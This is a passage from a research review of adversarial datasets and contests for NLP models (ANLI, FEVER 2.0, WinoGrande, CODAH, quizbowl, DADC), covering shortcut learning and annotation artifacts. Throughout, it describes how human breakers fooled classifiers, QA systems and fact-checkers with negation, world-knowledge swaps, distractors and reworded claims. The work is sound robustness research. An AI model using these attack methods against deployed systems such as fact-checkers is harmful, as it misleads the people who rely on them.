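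Training on WinoGrande also raised the score on the original schemas to 90.1%. The model may have learned something useful about pronouns, but Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that the improvement might come partly from patterns that the two sets shared and the filter had missed.

Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped create the challenge, concluded that solving the schemas didn't demonstrate general common-sense reasoning. In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned them that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow problem. The rules for a valid schema also proved hard to apply. For example, whether two words "often" occur together depends on the choice of texts.

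### Later scores

Models released after 2019 came closer to the human score on WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* (2025), which introduces a reworded version of the test, lists scores for models from 2023 and 2024: 80.2% for the largest Llama 2 model, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for GPT-4.

WinoGrande also leaves out two harder kinds of coreference. Its problems are only a sentence or two long, so they don't test whether a model can keep track of many people through a long document. The checkers also rejected problems without one clearly better answer, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can recognise a truly ambiguous pronoun.

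## World knowledge and multi-step reasoning

The correct label for an easily read sentence can depend on a fact the sentence doesn't state. One review in the 2017 contest praised a film as "pretty and light as a feather on the wind". Mahler and colleagues on the Ohio State team changed "feather" to "brick" and labelled the new sentence negative. Five of the six sentiment systems got it wrong. To label it correctly, a reader has to know that bricks are heavy.

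Other examples that fool models require several linked facts. A model may have seen each fact in training and still fail because it can't combine them.

### World knowledge in film reviews

Many of Ohio State's world-knowledge edits changed a comparison. One reviewer praised a film's "creepy elegance" and likened it to Dario Argento's horror films. The team replaced Argento's work with "a Jim Carrey comedy film", which turned the praise into mockery, and all six systems missed the change. All six also failed when "An inspiring story for teens and up" became "An inspiring story for racists".

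The Utrecht team, Staliūnaitė and Bonfil, relied on writers' reputations. A review had called the film *Oldboy* "Shakespearean in its violence" and its images worthy of Samuel Beckett or Dostoyevsky. The team changed "Shakespearean" to "EL James-ian", after the writer of *Fifty Shades of Grey*, and replaced Beckett and Dostoyevsky with "Paulo Coelho quotes". Only a few systems got the new version wrong.

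World knowledge had the lowest break rate of the four categories that Mahler and colleagues at Ohio State used. It accounted for 7 of the 27 pairs that broke no more than half of the systems, and the team concluded that such edits may have been easier for the systems than the team had expected. The team picked its most effective edits as examples, so the ones about bricks and racists are not typical of the category.

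A system can sometimes answer correctly without the relevant world knowledge. The *Oldboy* review also contains "violence", "nightmare" and "isolation". Once "Shakespearean" is removed, these words could lead a system to answer "negative" even if its training data never mentioned E. L. James. Unfavourable words can't be the whole explanation, since "racists" is also one and every system missed it, perhaps because it was rare in the training reviews, unlike "inspiring".

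The ranking also depends on how the team sorted its edits. In one pair, the team changed "a grim excuse for a romantic comedy" to "a grimly compelling horror film", and five systems failed to account for the fact that misery on screen can be a merit in a horror film. The team counted this as a semantic edit but acknowledged that it could be called world knowledge.

### Outside knowledge in Adversarial NLI

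Most ANLI examples seem to require outside knowledge. Williams and colleagues tagged 58.4% of the development pairs in A1, 62.7% in A2 and 63.9% in A3 as needing reasoning beyond what the two texts provide. No other category was as common.

Besides facts, the tag covers judgements about how plausible an event is and knowledge of how things contain one another, such as October being in autumn. The narrower tag for common facts, such as Australia being the land of koalas and kangaroos, applied to 19% of the pairs in A1 and about a quarter in A2 and A3.

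About half of the reasoning pairs had the label "neutral". In one, the passage describes an Indian politician whose brother was a novelist, and the hypothesis is that the brother was a novelist and a politician. The model answered "entailment". To answer correctly, a reader only has to notice that the hypothesis is plausible but the passage doesn't establish whether it is true, which requires no knowledge of India.

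These percentages are compatible with Ohio State's low break rate. As with negation and numbers, they are shares of the pairs that fooled a model, not the share of attempts that succeeded, so such hypotheses could make up much of the dataset even if the model got most of them right.

The same rough calculation used for numbers, based on the break rates from Nie and colleagues, gives about 10.7 reasoning breaks per 100 hypotheses in A1, 5.1 in A2 and 5.5 in A3. Reasoning breaks were therefore about half as frequent after A1, although their share of the dataset rose.

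A film review usually contains emotive words that point towards one of two labels, but an inference model has to decide whether a passage proves a claim, disproves it or does neither. A worker can make that decision harder just by mentioning something the passage leaves out.

Within the reasoning pairs, the RoBERTa model from A3 did best on likely events. It also did fairly well on containment, such as the fact that New York City is on the East Coast. Common facts were harder, and matters of opinion were hardest.

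### Changing one word

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) uses a simpler test that isolates knowledge about individual words. Its premises come from the training set of SNLI, the inference dataset based on photo captions. A program made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise, for example changing "a man holding a saxophone" to "a man holding an electric guitar".

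The replacements came from vocabulary lists for learners of English, and all of them appeared in the SNLI training data. The program discarded replacements that produced a word pair rarely found in Wikipedia, to avoid nonsense such as "Michael Syria" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. Three crowdworkers then checked each sentence pair. As in SNLI, they assumed that both sentences described the same event, so a visit to Alabama contradicts a visit to Mississippi.

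People scored an estimated 94.1% on the 8,193 new pairs, compared with 87.7% on SNLI. Three leading models trained on SNLI scored 22 to 33 points lower on the new pairs than on SNLI. A program that only looked up how the two words were related in WordNet, a database of word meanings, scored 85.8%.

The table gives accuracy for some of the categories. DecAtt is the word-matching model from the PAWS tests, and the other two models are recurrent networks.

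| Words replaced | Pairs | DecAtt | ESIM | Residual encoder | WordNet program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinals (fifth, 16th) | 663 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 5.4% | 40.7% |
| Planets (Mars, Venus) | 60 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 100% |
| Countries (Mexico, Peru) | 613 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 66.2% | 100% |
| Nationalities (Greek, Italian) | 755 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 70.9% | 78.5% |
| Colours (red, blue) | 699 | 85.0% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 98.7% |
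| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 894 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 70.5% |
| All categories | 8,193 | 51.9% | 65.6% | 62.2% | 85.8% |

The overall scores can mislead because 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions. A model that always answered "contradiction" would score 87%, more than any system in the table. The three models did badly partly because they tended to predict entailment. A model that relies on lexical overlap tends to label two sentences that differ by one word as an entailment, and Glockner and colleagues suggest that this also explains the high scores on synonyms.

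Word vectors made the problem worse. "Mexico" and "Peru" have similar vectors because they appear in similar texts, even though visiting one country does not mean visiting the other. DecAtt, which kept its vectors fixed during training, correctly identified 46% of the contradictions whose key words had the least similar vectors, but 20% of those whose key words had the most similar vectors.

ESIM could learn that two words exclude each other, but only from examples. It was right 40% of the time when the pair had never appeared in a training contradiction, and 91% when it had appeared in five to nine. Planets, unlike colours, are uncommon in photo captions. KIM, a version of ESIM with access to WordNet, scored 83.5% overall but got only 5% of the examples about planets right.

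Later models were much better at this kind of edit, as Chien and Kalita found with BERT.

### Common sense written for course credit

In *CODAH*, Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues (2019) had people write questions to test a broader kind of common sense. Most of the writers were computer science students, who earned extra credit for questions that fooled a BERT model. They could earn the same amount again if a question still fooled the model after it had trained on other participants' questions. This second reward discouraged them from repeating one trick.

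Each question describes a situation and offers four ways to continue it. In one, a man on a first date wants to break the ice. In the right continuation he makes a corny joke, and in one of the wrong ones he throws the ice at the wall.

The researchers removed faulty and ambiguous questions, which left 2,801. They kept questions that the model had answered correctly, so CODAH, unlike the ANLI test sets, doesn't consist entirely of examples that the model got wrong. The table gives accuracy for people and for two models trained on both CODAH and SWAG, an older set of similar questions about events in videos.

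| Category | Questions | People | BERT | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 87 | 97.6% | 58.2% | 48.7% |
| Words with several meanings | 108 | 91.7% | 63.9% | 56.2% |
| Negation | 116 | 100% | 65.2% | 62.4% |
| Idioms | 249 | 97.5% | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| Reference | 133 | 100% | 72.4% | 70.7% |
| Other | 2,108 | 94.9% | 70.2% | 65.9% |
| All | 2,801 | 95.3% | 69.5% | 65.5% |

Both models did worst on quantities and better than average on idioms, which surprised the researchers. But three-quarters of the questions were labeled "other" because annotators could not agree on categories that covered everything, so the table doesn't show which kinds of everyday knowledge the models lacked.

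BERT scored 84.2% on SWAG, almost 15 points more than on CODAH. Much of this gap may be due to SWAG's larger training set. When trained on only 2,241 SWAG questions, about as many as CODAH could provide, BERT scored 75.2% on SWAG, compared with 67.5% on CODAH when trained on CODAH alone. In the same comparison, GPT scored 63.6% on SWAG and 62.3% on CODAH. The gap between the models and people, who found CODAH easier than SWAG, is stronger evidence that the models lacked common sense.

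Given only the four continuations and not the situation, BERT still chose correctly 52.2% of the time and GPT 53.4%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from annotation artifacts, such as correct answers tending to have a certain length. But common sense can also rule out some continuations, such as one in which a man picks up his phone and calls his mother to tell her that he doesn't have his phone.

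### Chains of facts in quizbowl

Quizbowl writers often wrote questions that required linking two or more facts in sequence. Wallace and colleagues found multi-step reasoning in 25 of the 100 questions they sampled. One clue asks for the man honoured by the building where the "I Have a Dream" speech took place. Answering it requires identifying the building as the Lincoln Memorial and then the man as Abraham Lincoln, but the model answered "Martin Luther King Jr."

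The systems the writers attacked went from the words of a question to an answer in a single step, so they could not first find the Lincoln Memorial and then use it in a second search. Because the title of the speech is strongly associated with King, a one-step system is likely to give him as the answer.

Another 15 questions required the model to combine clues it had seen separately in training. One training question about the Battle of the Thames mentioned that Tecumseh, the Native American leader, died there. A new question described him as the man who died at that battle and whose brother Tenskwatawa lost influence over their tribe. The model answered "Battle of Tippecanoe". It had learned to name a battle from a mention of Tecumseh, but could not do the reverse.

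Twenty-six questions were difficult partly because the clue was new. For example, a question about Lillian Hellman's play *The Little Foxes* mentioned a critic who had praised it for getting the price of a dozen eggs right, which neither Wikipedia nor older quizbowl questions covered. Failure on such a clue is weak evidence about a model's reasoning, since a person who hadn't read the critic would also have to wait for an easier clue.

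Unfamiliar clues had little effect on the search system, presumably because words that match nothing add nothing to a text's score. But they could make the recurrent network lose an answer it already had. It identified Tiananmen Square from a mention of the *World Economic Herald*, but no longer did so after the question's writer added a clue about "the history of shaving". The phrase was a joking name for a poster of communist leaders, from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao.

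### Fact-checking systems in FEVER 2.0

Automated fact-checkers face a harder version of this problem, because they have to find the facts before combining them. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which breakers attacked eight such systems. For each claim, a system had to search Wikipedia and decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. It also had to return the right evidence sentences, unless Wikipedia didn't have enough evidence.

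The organisers scored each breaker team by multiplying the share of its claims that were valid by the systems' average failure rate. TMLab scored highest, with 66.8%. It produced many of its claims with the text generator GPT-2 and had people add the labels and evidence. A team from Columbia University came second among the qualifying teams, with 55.8%.

Kim and Allan (2019), in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, wrote most of their claims by hand and scored 51.5%. They lost points because only 65% of their claims passed the organisers' checks, compared with more than 80% for TMLab and Columbia. Dividing each team's score by its share of valid claims changes the ranking. The systems failed on about 80% of Kim and Allan's valid claims, 79% of TMLab's and 69% of Columbia's.

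The table shows how the eight systems did, on average, against the main types of attack.

| Attack | Claims | Right label | Right label and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the sizes of regions | 38 | 16% | 0% |
| Paraphrase using words from other texts | 9 | 43% | 0% |
| Comparing the dates of events on different pages | 24 | 24% | 8% |
| Rewriting a date | 94 | 34% | 28% |
| Replacing words | 71 | 29% | 29% |
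| Combining facts from several pages | 130 | 52% | 32% |
| Joining two claims with "and" or similar | 50 | 43% | 38% |

Kim and Allan used a template to generate claims comparing the sizes of regions. These required transitive reasoning (if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C). No system returned both the right label and the right evidence for any of these claims. The same was true of TMLab's paraphrases, but there were only nine of them.

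A Columbia team wrote the claims that compared events. One claim was that Indiana Territory's first governor "lived long enough to see" statehood. To check this, a system has to identify the governor as William Henry Harrison, find that Indiana became a state in 1816 and that Harrison died in 1841, and interpret "lived long enough to see" to mean that he died after statehood.

Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020) report in *DeSePtion* that their earlier system found all the necessary evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence, but for only 17% of those that needed two and 3% of those that needed three or more. About 83% of the supported and refuted claims in the original FEVER development data needed only one piece of evidence, so a system could score well without learning to link pages.

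This helps explain the results for claims based on several pages. The systems labeled 52% of these claims correctly, but had both the right label and the right evidence for only 32%. Some of the correct labels must have been lucky guesses or based on other clues.

The Columbia team was the only one to repair its system, improving the search for linked pages and adding rules for date arithmetic. The system's score on ordinary FEVER claims rose from 67.1% to 68.8%, and its weighted average score on the attacks rose from 32.9% to 36.6%. It still failed on most of the adversarial claims, even though the team had written many of them.

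### Later models and labels that expire

GPT-3's developers reported that the model, released in 2020, did little better than chance on ANLI (cited in Williams et al.). Models have since improved a great deal, including on the adversarial quizbowl questions.

Newer fact-checking systems often search for evidence and use a language model to judge it. An attacker can reword a claim so that the system searches for the wrong thing, and the model may then reach the wrong verdict even if it could have reasoned correctly from the right page. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey, concludes that fact-checking systems urgently need to become more resistant to attacks.

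Researchers still use the old datasets to test new models. For example, *Lost in Inference* (2024) tests large language models on ANLI's A3 development pairs. But some ANLI labels have become wrong since workers wrote them. The hypothesis that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old was true in 2019, because two films have that name. In 2026, the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that correctly calculates their ages from today's date will disagree with the official label.

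The same problem affects the hypothesis that *Henry V*, a television film from 2012, "is 7 years old this year". Williams and colleagues point out that the hypothesis's label depends on the current year and on the month the film was first broadcast. Adding the date of writing to the passage would establish the current year, but a model would still need to find the broadcast month.

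## Which phenomena broke nearly every system

A phenomenon can be common among the examples that fooled models because writers tried it often or because models usually failed on it. Researchers can tell which only by counting failed attempts as well as successful ones. Of the four main collections, only the 2017 contest has success rates by type of edit, and only for Ohio State's four broad categories. The other three mainly show which phenomena writers used.

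The table shows how often breakers used each phenomenon separately from how often it fooled systems. Where no success rate is available for the breakers' attempts, the table shows challenge-set results if there are any.

| Phenomenon | How often breakers used it | How often it worked | How many systems failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | ANLI: 6% of pairs in A1, 16% in A3. Offensive messages: 23 in 100 | No rate | Contest: four of six on three published edits, none on two others |
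| Hedges and degree words | No count | Contest: Utrecht's most productive type, but no rate | Contest: from about half to all six |
| Sarcasm and implied meaning | Offensive messages: 6 in 100 were sarcastic | Contest: highest of Ohio State's four categories | Contest: all six on both scare-quote pairs |
| Numbers | ANLI: 41% in A1, 20% in A3. Quizbowl: 5 in 100 | Stress test: models wrong on 69% to 79% of pairs | All six tested |
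| Paraphrase | Quizbowl: 38 in 100 | Targeted rewording: accuracy fell by 25 to 45 points | All three tested |
| Word order and overlap | No count | HANS: BERT wrong on 84% to 96% of pairs where the hypothesis did not follow | BERT and three older models |
| Coreference | ANLI: 16% in A1, 26% in A3 | Harder Quoref questions: scores fell by 15 to 18 points | Both tested |
| World knowledge and reasoning | ANLI: 58% in A1, 64% in A3. Quizbowl: 25 in 100 needed several steps | Contest: lowest of Ohio State's four categories | Contest: from a few to all six |

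Two kinds of language came closest to making every system fail. The first, from the contest, was praise or criticism that a reader has to infer, including the effect of phrases such as "just willing enough". The second, from the challenge sets, was pairs of sentences that share their words but differ in meaning. The evidence for the second kind is stronger because it comes from thousands of controlled pairs, although a larger version of BERT later got most of the simpler pairs right.

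### Break rates in the contest

Ohio State reported a break rate of 72.6%, but the organisers' table gives about 25% for each system. The organisers divided by the number of sentences instead of the number of pairs, which halves every rate, and they included the pairs from all four teams.

Li and colleagues published percentages from which one can work out how many pairs broke each system. If Utrecht submitted 49 pairs and VTeX 97, every percentage corresponds to a whole number of pairs, and the totals match the organisers' six overall figures. The table gives the resulting rates per pair, which are reconstructed rather than official results.

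| System | Ohio State (99 pairs) | Utrecht (49) | Melbourne (42) | VTeX (97) | All (287) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 71% | 80% | 45% | 19% | 51% |
| Organisers' bag-of-n-grams | 77% | 73% | 40% | 13% | 49% |
| Melbourne, trained on phrases | 71% | 67% | 45% | 19% | 49% |
| Melbourne, trained on sentences | 79% | 80% | 79% | 14% | 57% |
| Oxford convolutional network | 70% | 73% | 43% | 22% | 50% |
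| Stanford recursive network | 69% | 73% | 55% | 23% | 52% |

The teams that wrote their examples by hand broke the systems 73% of the time on average, compared with 28% for the two that relied on programs. The overall rate of about 51% therefore depends more on the mix of teams than on any kind of language. Li and colleagues concluded that about a third of the breakers' examples had fooled the systems, but this figure too came from dividing by the number of sentences.

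No design did much better than the others. The two simplest models, which count words and short phrases, did about as well as the networks. The Stanford and Oxford networks did not handle complex grammar any better, although Li and colleagues had expected them to.

The Melbourne team tuned its program's edits to fool its own sentence-trained network. The edits broke that network on 79% of pairs but the other five systems on only 40% to 55%. The hand-written pairs worked more evenly across the systems, so people seem to have found more general weaknesses than the program did.

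### Whether the systems failed together

Ettinger and colleagues found that most of the successful pairs tended to break multiple systems. Mahler and colleagues report that 72 of the 99 pairs in Ohio State's set broke more than half of the systems.

That count is weaker evidence of shared failure than it looks. Each system broke on about 73% of Ohio State's pairs, so about 78 pairs would have broken at least four of the six systems even if their failures had been unrelated. The four pairs that broke no system are better evidence that the systems behaved alike, because a pair would almost never leave all six unbroken if their failures were unrelated. The published counts also imply that the 72 successful pairs broke an average of at least five systems each.

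Systems that broke on the same pair did not always make the same mistake. Four systems broke on Utrecht's pair about the actor Bettis, but two got the original wrong and two got the edited version wrong, so their errors may have different causes.

Li and colleagues found that combining words with opposite sentiments fooled most of the systems, as in "if you love to waste your time". They suggest that a system may classify "on the rocks", meaning in trouble, as positive because "rock" is usually positive in reviews. They thought convolutional networks handled an added "not" or "un-" fairly well, but did less well when "more than" became "less than". They give no counts for these edits. Three of Ohio State's published negation edits each fooled four systems, while two others fooled none.

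### Ordinary sentences that four classifiers missed

The contest's systems came before BERT, and breakers had written half of the sentences to fool them. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) looked for shared failures in existing test data instead. They trained BERT, ELMo (another pretrained model), a recurrent network and a bag-of-words model on each of six datasets of news, reviews, tweets and other online posts.

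All four models misclassified 1,113 of the test sentences, but a quarter of these (277) were mislabeled. The remaining 836 made up 11.7% of the test data. The task was harder than the contest's because most of the datasets included neutral sentences and two distinguished strong opinions from milder ones.

Barnes and colleagues then tagged the sentences for 18 phenomena. The largest group, with 214 sentences, expressed no sentiment. The table gives the counts for some of the other groups. It also shows BERT's accuracy on the 836 sentences after training on film reviews, first with labels for whole sentences and then with labels for the phrases inside them as well.

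| Phenomenon | Sentences all four missed | BERT, sentence labels | BERT, phrase labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed opinions | 185 | 21.2% | 26.5% |
| Unusual spelling and hashtags | 180 | 40.3% | 43.5% |
| Idioms | 132 | 13.7% | 23.1% |
| Negation | 97 | 23.9% | 38.6% |
| World knowledge | 81 | 14.9% | 21.6% |
| Amplifiers ("really good") | 79 | 13.9% | 31.9% |
| Comparisons | 68 | 11.7% | 13.3% |
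| Sarcasm and irony | 58 | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| Modal expressions | 38 | 20.0% | 22.9% |
| Reducers ("kind of bad") | 13 | 7.7% | 23.1% |

Barnes and colleagues did not tag the sentences that the models got right, so the counts are not failure rates. The counts also seem to include mislabeled sentences, such as 34 of the 185 with mixed opinions. Mixed opinions may top the table simply because reviewers often write things like "The plot was nice, but a little slow."

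Modal expressions rank near the bottom, although phrases such as "could have been" worked well for the Utrecht team. These results are compatible because a modal verb often leaves the sentiment of an ordinary sentence unchanged, but the Utrecht team chose sentences in which it reversed the sentiment.

Barnes and colleagues compared correctly classified and misclassified sentences that contained a negation. The negation did not affect the words that expressed the opinion in 80% of the correctly classified sentences, but in only 25% of the misclassified ones. The distance between the negation and the word it affected was almost the same in both groups, at 2.5 and 2.7 words. The models seem to have learned to ignore negation, which leads to errors when the negation affects the words that express the opinion.

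BERT's accuracy gives some idea of how hard a phenomenon is, but it also depends on where the sentences came from. The version trained on sentence labels was one of the four classifiers, so by design it scored zero on the film reviews in the set. Phenomena that are common in film reviews therefore have low scores. The phrase labels raised accuracy on negation by almost 15 points but barely helped with comparisons, which remained among the hardest phenomena. One comparison says that a film will probably "stay in the shadow" of two earlier ones, so a reader has to work out which film comes off worse.

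### Questions that fooled models nobody had attacked

In the first round of the quizbowl study, writers attacked only the search system. Wallace and colleagues then tested the writers' questions on a simple neural model that averages word representations. The writers had not seen this model's answers, but its accuracy after a full question was 54.1% on ordinary questions and 32.4% on the writers' questions.

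In the second round, some writers targeted the recurrent network. Their questions were also hard for the other neural model but had little effect on the search system. Questions written against the search system again fooled all three systems. This may be because unfamiliar clues mislead neural networks but not the search system, while removing names makes a question harder for every system.

The questions written against the search system also defeated a stronger program, from the company Studio Ousia, that combined search, neural networks and a database of facts. The program had beaten a team of experts 475 points to 200 on ordinary questions, but on these it lost 300 to 30 to a team of similar strength.

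In ANLI, pairs that fooled RoBERTa usually fooled BERT, the weaker model, but pairs that fooled BERT were less likely to fool RoBERTa. The BERT model attacked in A1 got every item in that test set wrong, while a RoBERTa model trained on the same data got 47.6% right. On A2, which workers wrote to fool RoBERTa, BERT scored only 28.9%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

In rounds A2 and A3, workers faced a randomly chosen RoBERTa model each time, yet the models scored only about 20% on those rounds. Nie and colleagues concluded that workers had found weaknesses common to a whole class of models. But these models differed only in the random starting point of their training, so the result doesn't show that other designs had the same weaknesses.

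Williams and colleagues compared a wider range of models on the ANLI development pairs and found that related models gave similar answers. The correlation was 0.70 between BERT and ALBERT, a more compact variant, and 0.65 between RoBERTa and a compressed version of it. Another group, including XLNet and BART, agreed with one another but not with the RoBERTa models. The models therefore shared mistakes more within groups than across the whole set.

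Even the agreement within the XLNet group may reflect poor training rather than a shared difficulty with language. The XLNet models that Williams and colleagues used did poorly in the comparison, but the one that Nie and colleagues trained scored 55.1% on the ANLI test set, slightly better than their best RoBERTa model.

### What made an ANLI pair hard

Williams and colleagues ranked reference as the hardest type of inference for the models overall, although the probable mix-up in their table headings makes this doubtful. "Tricky" pairs (those involving wordplay, word order or implied meaning) and pairs that need outside reasoning came next. The differences are also small. The RoBERTa model from A3 gave the correct label an average probability of 0.52 for numerical pairs and between 0.41 and 0.45 for all the other main types.

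Scores varied more with the source text. The same model averaged 0.55 on pairs from Wikipedia but between 0.22 and 0.26 on every other kind of text. Numbers were the easiest type in Wikipedia pairs, at 0.58, and the hardest in news, at 0.19. Only about 34 of the news pairs involved numbers, and workers wrote all of them to fool this model or close copies of it. Most of the Wikipedia pairs came from earlier rounds, whose training data the model had seen. We therefore can't separate the effect of the source text from the effect of workers targeting this model.

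Breakers' writing habits also shaped the collections. Nie and colleagues put some workers' pairs only in the test set. A RoBERTa model without ANLI training scored about the same on these pairs (31.4%) as on the whole test set (31.1%). After ANLI training, it scored 49.7% on these pairs and 53.7% overall. Part of the improvement seems to have come from learning how particular people write, so a type of inference may look easier than it is if the same few workers wrote many of the examples.

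### Linguists against a question-answering model in 2022

*longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a later contest, in which a team from the University of Texas at Austin wrote 100 questions about short passages to fool a question-answering model. The model had to answer with words from the passage. The team came first, and the model failed on 62% of its questions, though the organisers had not yet validated that figure.

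The team began by trying a long list of strategies on small samples. The list included negation, modal verbs, quantifiers and complicated grammar. The model handled most types of question well, and only a few strategies consistently fooled it more than half of the time. Kovatchev and colleagues don't give a rate for each one, but they do say which they chose for the contest:

- distractors, such as a second person who could be the answer to a "who" question
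- reasoning about numbers or dates
- sentences that are easy to misread at first
- difficult coreference
- questions about lists
- common sense

Negation, which was common in the earlier collections, was not on the final list. The team wanted the highest possible error rate, not a sample of everything that could fool the model, so it may have chosen other phenomena that caused more errors.

Questions about dates were very successful at fooling the model, but few passages had enough dates to support them. In one passage, the *Grand Ole Opry*, a country music show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked where the show was on June 13, 1935, and the model incorrectly answered the Dixie Tabernacle. Distractors were effective and widely usable, if the passage named several people or things of the right kind. Misleading grammar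 suited many passages, but the model often handled it correctly.

The 62% error rate is not comparable to the 8% to 9% of hypotheses that became verified breaks in the later rounds of ANLI. The Texas team had tested its strategies beforehand, spent 5 to 10 minutes on each passage and could skip unpromising ones. ANLI's rate covers every hypothesis the workers tried, including early attempts that failed.

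## What the breaks showed about learned shortcuts

Systems of different designs often failed on the same sentences. Many researchers concluded that the systems had learned the same easy cues from the same training data.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on test examples from the same source as the training data but fails on examples from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network learned to tell them apart by position instead of shape. An ordinary test couldn't reveal this because its pictures had the same layout. When the shapes moved to other corners, the network did no better than guessing.

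Shared failures are weak evidence that models learned the same shortcut, because weak models of any design may fail on a hard sentence. To conclude that they share a shortcut, researchers need to show three things. The training data must contain a cue that predicts the label, which researchers can check by counting. The models must rely on that cue, which researchers can test with examples where the cue is missing or points to the wrong label. The cue must also explain the failures better than the alternatives do.

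### Predicting the label without the premise

The clearest evidence of cues in training data comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to decide, but in 2018 two groups trained models that did much better than chance without seeing the premise.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple word-averaging model, to label sentence pairs from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs and about 53% of the MultiNLI pairs correctly. Always giving the most common label would score about 35%.

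In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a recurrent network that read only the hypothesis. On six of ten datasets, it did better than always guessing the most common answer. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On a dataset generated automatically from older annotations, it scored 86.6%, while the best published model that read both sentences scored 80.6%. On the other four datasets, it just gave the most common answer, so not every inference dataset has such cues.

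Crowdworkers left these cues, called annotation artifacts, when they wrote the hypotheses. They had to write many sentences quickly and seem to have fallen into a few habits.

| Label | Typical words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "animal", "instrument", "outdoors" | Replacing a specific word with a general one |
| Neutral | "tall", "sad", "because" | Adding a plausible detail or reason |
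| Contradiction | "nobody", "sleeping", "cat" | Denying the premise or swapping the activity or animal |

The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged some of this. Their example was two dogs running through a field, with sample hypotheses about animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick and pets sitting on a couch. Length was another cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words and punctuation marks combined were neutral.

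To find out how much full models benefited from shortcuts, Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair "easy" if fastText had labelled it correctly without the premise, and "hard" otherwise. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that most of the models' success came from easy pairs, but these made up two-thirds of the test, so they would supply most of any good model's correct answers. The score on the hard pairs also suggests that the model was making real use of the premise.

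The gap narrowed with pretraining. Nie and colleagues report that a RoBERTa model without ANLI training scored 92.7% on SNLI and 84.5% on its hard pairs. The difference was 8 points, compared with 14 for the older model.

They also trained RoBERTa without the premise. The table compares it with the full model.

| Training data | Reads the premise | SNLI | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MultiNLI | No | 71.8% | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
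| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | No | 71.4% | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | Yes | 92.6% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Cues from the older datasets were useless on ANLI, where guessing would score 33%. This is unsurprising, because workers had to fool models trained on those datasets. But the model trained on ANLI hypotheses scored well above chance, so ANLI has its own artifacts. On A2 and A3, reading the premise added less than 3 points. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test, since a model trained only on ANLI still scored about 86% on MultiNLI. Whatever the cause, the full model's scores on those two rounds are weak evidence that it was reasoning from the premise.

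### How a word earns a large weight

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word indicates a label by dividing the number of times the word appears with that label by the number of times it appears at all. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) report that the capitalised word "Nobody" appears 592 times in 133,629 pairs from SNLI's training data, and that 93% of the hypotheses containing it (about 551) are contradictions.

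The three SNLI labels are about equally common, so the odds of a contradiction are about 1 to 2 before a classifier reads anything. Among hypotheses with "Nobody", the odds are 551 to 41, or about 13 to 1, so the word multiplies the odds by about 27. A classifier that adds up weights typically works with the natural logarithm of the odds. If it treated each word separately, it would give "Nobody" a weight of about 3.3 towards contradiction.

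The premise "The beach is deserted" entails the hypothesis "Nobody is on the beach". But for a classifier that reads only the hypothesis, the word "nobody" puts the odds at 13 to 1 in favour of a contradiction, and the other words are too ordinary to reverse them.

A model gains little in training by dropping the rule. Handling all 41 exceptions correctly would raise its training accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

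Counts like these describe the data but don't show what a trained model does with it. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) tested models by giving them a single word in place of a pair of sentences. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly tied to it with the 50 most weakly tied. A model trained on SNLI gave "contradiction" an average of 12.5 points more probability for the strongly tied words, and "entailment" 14.7 points more. On a far smaller dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the words may have less influence in a full sentence.

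### Missing examples, weak models and faulty tests

A model may fail on a challenge set because it learned a shortcut it could have avoided, because its design prevents it from making the distinction being tested, or because the challenge set is flawed. To separate these explanations, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, trained a model further on a small number of challenge examples, then tested it on new challenge examples and on the original test.

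| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The challenge score catches up and the original score holds | The original training data lacked such examples |
| Neither score changes much | The model cannot learn the distinction |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has artifacts that the other lacks |

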